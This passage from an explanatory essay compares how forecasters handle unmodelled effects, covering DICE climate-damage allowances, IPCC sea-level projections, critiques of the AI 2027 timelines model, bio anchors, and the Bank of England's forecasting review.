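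The social cost of carbon in that version was $31 a ton. Nordhaus did not publish a figure without the allowance, but another of his results allows an estimate. Restoring the previous version's damage constant, which was 13% higher, raised the cost of carbon by 14%. The cost therefore moves nearly in proportion to the damages, and the 25% allowance accounts for roughly $6 of the $31.

Nordhaus also widened the range by judgement. The statistical error in the damage constant was only about 13% of its value, but he used 50% to account for disagreement over the form of the equation and the studies' reliance on one another. Combined with uncertainty about economic growth and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, this gave an 80% interval of $7 to $77 for the cost of carbon.

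*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the current version of DICE, which splits the allowance in two. One part covers tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in the climate system becomes hard to stop or reverse. The other is an adjustment by judgement for everything else. The last column below divides the paper's baseline cost of carbon, $66 a ton, in proportion to the damages.

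| Source of the estimate | Output lost at 3 °C | Approximate part of the $66 |
|---|---|---|
| Published damage studies | 1.6% | $34 |
| Tipping points | 1.0% | $21 |
| Judgemental adjustment | 0.5% | $11 |
| Total | 3.1% | $66 |

The proportional split is less reliable for large changes. In a scenario with damages of 9% at 3 °C, almost three times the standard figure, the cost of carbon was $124, less than double its standard value. Even so, the two allowances now account for nearly half of the official damages. The 2017 allowance, which was also supposed to cover catastrophes, added 25% to the measured damages. Its two replacements add more than 90%, which suggests that the modellers later judged 25% too low.

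The tipping-point figure comes from Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*. They combined existing studies of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost and disintegrating ice sheets, and estimated that these raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with about a 10% chance of more than doubling it. DICE includes a single figure of 1%, so a user sees the average loss but not the small chance of a much larger one.

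### Is the percentage arbitrary?

The 2017 paper doesn't show why the allowance should be 25% rather than 10% or 100%. At least one later survey, which estimated much higher damages than Nordhaus had, reused the 25% for its own omissions. A round number can become a convention this way without new evidence for it.

In a working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) give three reasons for the 0.5%: impacts that researchers cannot yet quantify reliably, uncertainty, and recent research that the survey of studies does not reflect. If one of these reasons no longer applies, for example because the survey has been updated to include the recent research, nobody can tell how much of the 0.5% to remove. Lifland's single delay for unknown mistakes and data shortages has the same problem.

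Critics also object that one percentage cannot represent a long list of separate harms. *Omitted Damages*, a report on what the social cost of carbon leaves out, lists them by category, including wildfires, pests, lost species, storm surges on top of higher seas, and the effect of extreme heat on workers. DICE has no separate wildfire number that a reader could change if they thought economists had underestimated wildfires.

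As with the machine, a correction that is about right where there are data can be far off outside that range, so the shape of the allowance matters as well as its size. Each part of the DICE damages rises with the square of the warming, so the 0.5% added by judgement at 3 °C becomes 0.9% at 4 °C. If the omitted harm were instead zero up to 2 °C and rose with the square of any warming beyond that, the same 0.5% at 3 °C would become 2% at 4 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their equation does not allow for possible thresholds of this sort and is unsuitable above about 4 °C, where there is very little evidence.

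Some critics think the whole approach understates the damage from climate change. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) accuses economists of seriously misrepresenting what scientists have written about tipping points and so trivialising the damage. According to CleanTechnica's *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong* (2026), a study by researchers associated with the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker argues that widely used models smooth damage over time and ignore shocks and cascading failures. Adding a fixed percentage to a smooth damage curve raises the curve but leaves it smooth, so no percentage would meet that objection.

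The usual reply is that leaving the allowance out also means choosing a number, zero. The studies behind DICE generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and it is hard to believe that these cost nothing. A guess of the right sign is closer to the true value than zero is if it is less than twice that value, so the 0.5% is an improvement if the omitted harm at 3 °C exceeds 0.25% of output. Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* defends the tipping-point estimate on similar grounds. It concedes that such a figure is falsely precise and provisional, but considers it better than no estimate.

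This reply is sound about accuracy but leaves out how people read the result. Once a model has a line for omitted damages, users may assume that the figure is about right and stop questioning it, which would be a mistake if the true figure were 5% of output.

The argument over the allowance can also distract from larger disagreements. Howard and Sterner (2016) concluded that the 2013 version of DICE understated even non-catastrophic damages by 179% to 264%, which presumably means that the corrected figure is about three times as high. They blamed duplicate estimates and omitted variables in earlier surveys. *Between Two Worlds* compares later surveys by the two camps and traces the gap partly to method and partly to subjective decisions about which studies to include and how to weight them. The "measured" damages therefore also contain a good deal of judgement, which is less visible than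 the 0.5%.

The discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, affects the estimate more than either allowance does. Lowering it from a constant 3% to 2% raises the DICE cost of carbon from $87 to $176. Someone with limited time to improve the estimate would do better to examine the discount rate first.

### Rapid ice loss in sea-level projections

Ice sheets raise the sea when their surface melts and when their glaciers carry ice into the ocean. Scientists can model surface melting fairly well, but the flow of ice is harder to model because it can speed itself up. Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on ground that is below sea level and gets deeper further inland. Floating shelves of ice hold the glaciers back. If warm water thins the shelves, the glaciers flow faster and retreat onto deeper ground, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster still.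 Some scientists have also proposed that very tall ice cliffs without a shelf in front of them would collapse under their own weight, one after another.

Satellites have tracked these changes only since the early 1990s, and nobody has watched an ice sheet collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN's member governments, has dealt with this process differently in each of its recent reports.

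| Report | Rise by about 2100, highest-emissions scenario | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26–59 cm | Outside the range, with an example in the text |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm | A judged amount inside the range, with a possible addition in the text |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm | Largely outside the range, with a separate low-confidence outcome approaching 2 m |

The scenarios, starting dates and meanings of the ranges differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

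In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise across all its scenarios. It assumed that the ice sheets would keep losing ice through faster flow at the 1993–2003 rate. The panel noted in the table's heading that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, because it had found too little published research to estimate them. In the accompanying text, it gave the illustration that the upper ends of the scenario ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow increased in proportion to warming. It added that it could not rule out larger values or give an upper limit.

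Many readers took 59 cm as the upper limit anyway. Because the panel's 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 cm, some commentators concluded that the threat had shrunk, although part of the change came from what the new range left out. Planners who had read the new report more closely had to devise correction terms for their own countries. In 2008 a Dutch government committee on flood protection told the country to prepare for a rise of 65 to 130 cm by 2100, a figure that included the effect of sinking land. In 2009 the UK's official climate projections added an extreme scenario of 93 to 190 cm for testing coastal defences.

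By 2013 there was more research on ice flow, and the panel included a contribution from it in the headline range. The panel used almost the same range for this contribution in every emissions scenario, explaining that ice flow probably does depend on emissions but that nobody knew enough to say how. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, the panel could estimate the size of the discrepancy but knew almost nothing about how it varied with emissions.

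The panel made a second correction to the range as a whole. Taken at face value, the models' results gave an interval with a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The panel kept the same numbers but called them only "likely", which in its vocabulary means a chance of at least 66%. This allowed for faults in the models without specifying them. The panel also stated that if the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level collapsed, the sea could rise well above the range, though probably no more than several tenths of a metre above it.

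### Asking experts in a structured way

The 2021 report restricted its main range to processes that the panel understood with at least medium confidence. For the others, it published a second set of projections, labelled low confidence. Under very high emissions, the upper end of the central two-thirds of outcomes was 1.01 m in the main set and 1.60 m in the second. The summary for governments stated that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150, could not be ruled out.

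The second set drew on a computer model in which ice cliffs collapse and on structured expert judgement, a formal way of combining experts' estimates. In a 2019 study led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, 22 ice-sheet experts gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each quantity. They also answered test questions with answers known to the organisers, who gave more weight to experts whose ranges were accurate and reasonably narrow. For 5 °C of warming, the combined median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2 °C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm.

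The test questions give this method an advantage over the AI forecasters' adjustments, which have no track record to weight them by. But an expert who gives good ranges for facts about today's ice sheets may not be as good at predicting how the ice sheets will behave in 2100. The 22 experts may also share errors because they had read much of the same research.

The panel chose this layout partly because of how people had used its earlier reports. Robert Kopp, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues examined how regional assessments and planning guidance had simplified the panel's ranges, and later published their review in 2023. The simplified versions tended to leave out uncertainty that the panel could not quantify, and a separate high outcome is harder to leave out than a sentence in the text.

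Research since then has been mixed. Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues reported in 2024 that Thwaites, the West Antarctic glacier that worries scientists most, would probably not undergo runaway cliff collapse this century even if it lost its floating ice shelf at once. This weakens the case for one of the two sources behind the low-confidence outcome, but other forms of rapid retreat remain possible. In 2025, Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that Hektoria Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula retreated about 8 km in two months in late 2022. They concluded that the ice had been resting on a flat bed, then thinned until it floated and broke up. Other scientists doubt that so much of it was resting on the ground beforehand, and Hektoria is tiny compared with Thwaites.

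Also in 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the panel's projections from the mid-1990s against three decades of measurements. The middle projection was a rise of nearly 8 cm, and the sea rose about 9 cm. But the projection was more than 2 cm too low for the ice sheets, so it must have been about 1 cm too high for everything else, and the total was nearly right partly because these errors offset each other. A planner who judged the projection by its total would have had no reason to add a correction for ice, even though the ice estimate was poor and ice loss can speed up.

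### Inside the number or beside it

Nordhaus included his 25% allowance in the headline figure of $31, so everyone who used that figure also used the allowance, including officials who had never opened the supporting information where he mentions it. The panel gave its 2007 allowance separately from the headline figure, and many readers never saw it. Including the 20 cm would have raised the top of the range from 59 to 79 cm. The range would then have been more useful to someone planning a sea wall, but the panel would have had to defend a figure it regarded as only an illustration.

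The better position depends partly on what the forecast is for. A cost-benefit calculation needs an average, so it can make little use of a separate outcome with no probability attached. DICE could include tipping points only after Dietz and colleagues had turned them into an average loss. A coastal engineer sometimes needs to see the extreme outcome separately, because an average would hide it. A seaside path can be rebuilt if the sea rises faster than expected, so its designer can plan for the main range, but a nuclear power station that has to last until 2100 needs protection against the 2 m outcome even if it is unlikely.

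Writing the allowance down also made it easier to replace. Researchers could ask what the 25% covered, and the part for catastrophes became a separate item based on a study. The panel's sentence about ice flow was likewise replaced by an amount set by judgement in 2013, and then by a published distribution in 2021. A more detailed model might have achieved the same, but only by adding complexity that may not improve accuracy. DICE has about two and a half times as many variables and equations as it had in 1992, and Barrage and Nordhaus remark that it will take a few more decades to find out whether this has made it more accurate.

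In both cases, the written allowance grew as people studied it. This would fit with a tendency to choose small numbers for effects that people cannot measure, since a large guess is more embarrassing to defend. But the evidence is weak, because nobody yet knows the true damages or the sea level in 2100, and the work on Thwaites may bring the highest ice estimates back down.

The direction of a correction should be checked as carefully as its size. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term starts centred on zero, so the data can move it either way. Nordhaus's 25% correction could only raise the damages, and Lifland and Jurkovic's entry for unknown gaps could only delay the superhuman coder. A one-directional correction is reasonable if the modeller has grounds to think that the omissions mostly work in that direction. A list of missing harms supports this for climate damage, but the grounds are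 weaker for AI because there could be unknown shortcuts as well as unknown obstacles.

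## Which choice is more transparent

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who objected to the AI 2027 model's accelerating time horizons, published a critique of the model. Much of it dealt with the broader question of whether forecasters should write equations for processes they have no data on. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in a comment, and the AI Futures Project published a longer response later that year. The project thought that publishing even a flawed model at least lets readers see the reasoning, while titotal thought that it makes guesses seem more authoritative than they are.

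### The case against an unvalidated model

titotal wanted a model to have either strong theoretical grounds or a good record against data before anyone acted on it, and found neither in AI 2027. By titotal's count, the simpler of its two methods had nine parameters, while METR's record of time horizons had 11 points. titotal drew six curves through those points, each with a plausible argument for trusting some of them and ignoring others. The curves put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and drew them to show that a forecaster could start from almost any date and find a curve to match.

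In titotal's view, the extra parts made the problem worse. A casual reader who sees graphs, code and five research supplements will tend to assume that the forecast date came from the data. One commenter compared this to a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economies with public debt above 90% of national output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper when arguing for spending cuts. Three years later, other economists obtained the spreadsheet and found that it left out five countries by mistake. After they corrected this and changed some disputed choices about data and weighting, average growth was 2.2%. The paper would probably have had less influence if it had said only that high debt seemed dangerous.

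The same case also supports publishing the calculations behind a result. Critics could not find the mistake until they had the spreadsheet, and by then the result had been in use for three years. The AI 2027 forecasters released their code with the forecast, and titotal's critique appeared within three months.

### The case for publishing it anyway

The AI Futures Project conceded that its evidence was much weaker than a physicist's, but argued that the alternative was intuition alone and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland added that people cannot avoid forecasting AI, because many ordinary decisions depend on how AI develops. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it will not upend legal careers soon.

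Suppose a law degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost earnings. It adds $300,000 to lifetime earnings if AI does not affect the profession, and nothing if AI takes over the work by the time the student graduates. The student either gains $100,000 or loses $200,000, so the degree is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is below one in three. If the degree added $600,000 instead, it would be worthwhile at any chance below two in three.

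titotal's advice was to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would be disastrous if the forecast proved wrong. The $600,000 degree is a plan of this kind, since it pays whether the chance is 30% or 55%. The $300,000 degree is not, and neither is skipping it, so the student needs at least a rough probability. Lifland also pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean very different things. If AI is equally likely to reach the milestone in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance for the next three years is 0.3%. Giving even a little weight to the views of people at AI companies makes it far higher.

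This shows that people need probabilities, but not that they should take them from this model. The model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 as published, and about 30% after corrections. A student who had treated the 55% as the chance of a takeover would have turned down the $300,000 degree and regretted it a few months later. A more cautious student, who started at 20% and gave the model a quarter of the weight, would have arrived at 29% before the corrections and 23% after them, and enrolled either way. The project's members never asked for more trust than that, and they also use other evidence. titotal's objection is therefore stronger against readers who take the model's date as a finding than against those who treat it as one opinion among several.

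### What critics found in the code

The most useful part of titotal's critique came from running the model backwards. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start of the simulation and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. To fill in the values between, Lifland meant the program to multiply the gain (the part above 1) by a constant factor at each step, but it multiplied the whole speedup, including the 1, by a constant factor instead.

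| Progress from the starting point to a superhuman coder | Research speed as programmed | Research speed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the distance before the start | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| At the start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| At the end | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The first row cannot be right, because the multiplier compares research with and without AI, and 0.66 would mean that early AI tools had slowed researchers down by a third. titotal got a value of about 0.6 for 2022 and compared it with Jurkovic's own view that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% between 2022 and 2024.

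Fixing this bug alone delayed the median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project then made the other corrections that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, along with a few small ones of its own. Together they moved Lifland's median in the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The project had offered to pay for criticism, and it gave each critic $500.

Nobody could have corrected an intuitive forecast of "August 2027" in this way, because it would have had no formula to run backwards. But a forecaster without a formula also can't make an interpolation error. The number of mistakes that critics find in explicit models is evidence that people can check these models, but not that they contain fewer mistakes than intuitive forecasts. As with diminishing returns, correcting a mistake doesn't guarantee a more accurate date.

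Explicit assumptions also help forecasters find where they disagree. Kokotajlo had strongly disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. When he read the details, he found that Sanders expected transformative AI to need 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation to run than GPT-4. They could then discuss that number instead of exchanging predicted dates.

But publishing the code made the model transparent mainly to people who could read the code and had weeks to spend on it. The write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal had to work them out from about 300 lines of code. The forecasters also put a revised model on the website without announcing it, after titotal had written most of the critique.

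### Rerunning older models

An explicit model can also remain useful after some of its inputs prove wrong. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. It then estimated when a company could afford that much, with a median of around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs with what happened. Cotra had been nearly right about spending on AI and the price of computation, but had expected software efficiency to improve by 30% a year when it improved by 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

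Cotra had written down where the 30% came from. The main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate by judgement, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear scores than they would on transformative AI. Readers can therefore separate the error in the data from the error in the adjustment. The table shows how long it would take to cover 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance in Cotra's model, if growth stayed constant.

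| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, Cotra's adjusted figure | 3.6x | 22 |
| 1.7x, the figure before adjustment | 4.7x | 18 |
| 3x, the later estimate | 8.3x | 13 |
| 3x, with the other inputs corrected too | 10.7x | 12 |

Cotra's own median was later than the first row implies, partly because spending growth slows in the full model. In this simplified version, the adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years of error and the measurement for about five. Later research found that software improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so Cotra had adjusted in the wrong direction. If the report had given only the 30%, nobody could have worked this out.

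Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up research. It originally predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040. In 2025, John Crox reran the model with newer data. Astral Codex Ten gives the result as 2030 and attributes it to Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox had changed two inputs.

| Input changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
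| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Less effective compute needed | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the average of Crox's scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to 2035. The growth rates were measured, but the lower requirement came from Crox's judgement that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024, combined with Davidson's guess about how much more computation the rest would need. This reduced the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, adjusted for software efficiency. That judgement alone moved the date more than the new data did.

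The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updated versions of Davidson's model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034 with its median parameters.

Rerunning a model does not change its basic assumptions. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's model assumes that AI companies will reach artificial general intelligence by improving and scaling up current methods. If artificial general intelligence requires a new method instead, more accurate growth rates will not correct the forecast date. Crox also reran only Davidson's model, so the claim that Cotra's model would have done well with the right inputs rests on arithmetic like that in the table above.

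### What an explicit model can hide

Some readers of titotal's critique concluded that the AI 2027 parameters were there mainly to support the forecasters' intuitions. One commented that if a curve is very sensitive to its parameters and forecasters pick whichever values feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland replied that the forecasters had tried not to do this but had probably done it to some extent, and accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the result. But the modelling had also changed the forecasters' minds, and was a large part of why Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. In December 2025, Kokotajlo again noticed that the new model clashed with intuition, and mostly went with the model.

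A wide range of results can also make a model seem to include more uncertainty than it does. In every accelerating run of the original model, each doubling of the time horizon took exactly 10% less time than the last. The simulation never varied this figure, although it was one of the most influential in the model. The broad spread of dates gave readers no reason to suspect that this uncertainty was missing. Lifland added a range for the figure in the revised version.

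The AI 2027 website also showed a graph of METR's measurements with a rising curve through them. titotal found that the model had not produced this curve, though it looked like the model's forecast. It was a separate illustration in which each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, but a bug kept it from following that rule. The graph also left out the two oldest AIs in METR's data and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Members of the team later plotted new AIs on versions of this graph and described the results as support for their prediction.

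The AI Futures Project apologised, but thought titotal had exaggerated the mistake's importance. It argued that the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if the team had plotted a real run. This may be right, but readers could not have known it, because they were judging the model by how well the data fitted a curve that the model had not produced.

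People also misunderstood how the model related to the scenario. One reader who knew the drafts described the timelines model as a sanity check, like a quick estimate in the middle of an essay. Another reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the scenario had not come from the models. Kokotajlo thought these descriptions understated the models' role, and he reconstructed the history with Lifland.

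The team had worked on the scenario and the supporting research in parallel for months. They set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time, based on arguments about training AI to work independently and on a crude early version of the list of gaps. Later modelling and new evidence moved the median to 2028. They kept 2027 because rewriting the story would have taken a long time and changed little of substance, but they say they would have changed the date if the model had made 2027 implausible. Other supplements influenced the story more directly. For example, they used the forecast of computing power directly in the story.

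Checking an existing view against a model provides evidence only if the check could have failed. Suppose a forecaster gives a view a 50% chance of being right, and the model's output would match it 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. A match then raises the chance to 60%. But if the forecaster can keep changing parameters until the output matches, so that it matches 90% of the time whether the view is right or wrong, the chance stays at 50%. Readers of AI 2027 could see the parameters but not how hard the team had tried to get results that contradicted its view.

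The website now says that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add this warning because he feared that people new to such forecasts would dismiss the work as useless. The website now also explains that the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

### The Bank of England's forecasts

The Bank of England has a much longer record of combining a formal model with judgement. In late 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5%, but a year later inflation passed 11%. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he reported in April 2024.

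The Bank's central model, COMPASS, dates from 2011 and leaves out some important influences, including the details of banking and energy prices. Staff estimated their effects with separate models and entered the results into COMPASS as adjustments. The committee that sets interest rates added its own judgements to produce the final forecast. The Bank published that forecast and explained the main judgements behind it, but did not publish what COMPASS would have forecast by itself.

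Bernanke found significant shortcomings in COMPASS and some badly outdated software. Years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to work out alternative scenarios. Bernanke accepted that forecasters need judgement, but worried that heavy use of it could hide problems in the model, reduce the pressure to fix them, and encourage small changes to the previous forecast when a bigger rethink was necessary.

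Bernanke also criticized how the Bank explained its forecasts. The main inflation forecast assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, even when the committee thought that path unlikely. A reader who missed this could mistake a conditional forecast for what the Bank actually expected. The Bank also used fan charts, which show uncertainty as shaded bands around a forecast. Bernanke considered their conceptual basis weak and found that the public paid them little attention. He recommended replacing them with alternative scenarios, and replacing or at least overhauling COMPASS.

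The Bank committed to acting on the recommendations. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, the minutes of its meetings have included a statement from each committee member, so readers can see how each one weighs the evidence. Replacing the models and software takes longer.

Bernanke's findings suggest that an organisation should count its recurring adjustments. If staff correct for energy prices every quarter, they already have a model of energy prices, and outsiders could check it more easily if it were written as an equation. The findings do not settle whether the Bank should have put energy and banking into COMPASS, because a larger model would also have needed maintenance, and the Bank had not devoted enough resources to the one it had.

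### Which remedies help

Publishing the model output beside the final forecast takes little effort and lets anyone score both later. The Bank's practice prevented outsiders from doing this, but the AI Futures Project now routinely publishes both. An itemised list of adjustments also gives the reasons for them. Lifland's December 2025 summary gave only the main adjustments, but a supplement lists every one Lifland considered. Giving each adjustment its own number avoids the problem of a single combined delay.

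Editable parameters let readers test explanations as well as values. One reader of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found that removing the acceleration in time horizons lengthened the period from an Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. This was puzzling because time horizon is supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder. One of the developers suspected that the period was longer because it started later, when computing power would be growing more slowly. To check this, the developer lengthened the first doubling instead, which delayed the Automated Coder to almost the same date. The period was four years and two months in both cases, which fitted the explanation, although the developer later thought that the shape of the automation curve might also play a part.

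The same reader found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt they had to trust whoever had estimated them. The equations were scattered across the website, so the reader asked an AI to collect them. The reader reported a decent understanding of the model only after spending about an hour with its developers, which few readers can do. The project's website puts the five most influential parameters first and lets visitors switch some features off, which probably helps more people than the full list does.

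Sensitivity analysis shows which parameters deserve prominence, but only if the forecaster tests a wide enough range of values. Lifland and Jurkovic tested maximum RE-Bench scores between 1.75 and 2.25 and wrote that the choice made little difference. titotal pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, the target score of 1.5 would never be reached. A maximum that low may be implausible, but Lifland and Jurkovic originally stated their conclusion without limiting it to the range they tested. They have since added that limit.

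Cotra had discussed which parameters mattered most and given readers a tool for changing them, but the report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research said one reason was that the model used single values instead of ranges for software progress and the falling price of computation. Cotra had also admitted to spending less time on software progress than on any other main input. A forecaster could list the parameters that matter most and those that have had the least research, and start with any that appear on both lists.

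A backcast would have exposed the interpolation bug before publication, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. But a backcast can also make a faulty model look more accurate. The bug made past AI research look much slower, which happened to improve the fit between the steady-growth version of the model and METR's earliest results. The accelerating version fitted much better after the bug was corrected, but the forecasters attribute this largely to luck because they had never tested it.

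The newer model starts its simulation in 2012, so anyone can compare its early results with history. But the forecasters used past estimates of AI's effect on research to choose the model's equations and parameters, so a good match with those estimates is not independent evidence. For an independent test, they would need to set aside some of the historical data until they had finished the model.

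Setting parameters before seeing the results guards against tuning them. When the project repeated titotal's test, it collected six people's estimates of how much past AIs had sped up research before looking at the corrected backcast. Lifland also estimated how quickly the time horizon doublings speed up before seeing the results, but the project knew what those estimates implied when it chose between them. Publishing the original estimates along with the final choice lets readers see where forecasters used judgement after seeing the results.

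There is little evidence on whether any of this helps readers understand a forecast. The best support is for stating probabilities. In a study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), people made better decisions about salting icy roads when the forecast included the chance of freezing as well as the expected temperature.

Showing people how a model works has had more mixed results. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the inputs and the answer. People who saw a calculation with only two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following the model when that would have helped. People who saw the calculation were also worse at correcting the model's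 large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Pointing out what was unusual about an apartment helped them.

These participants did not study a forecast for weeks as titotal did, so the result provides little evidence about expert critics. For everyone else, it suggests that a complete set of equations is less useful than a short warning beside the forecast about where the model is likely to fail.
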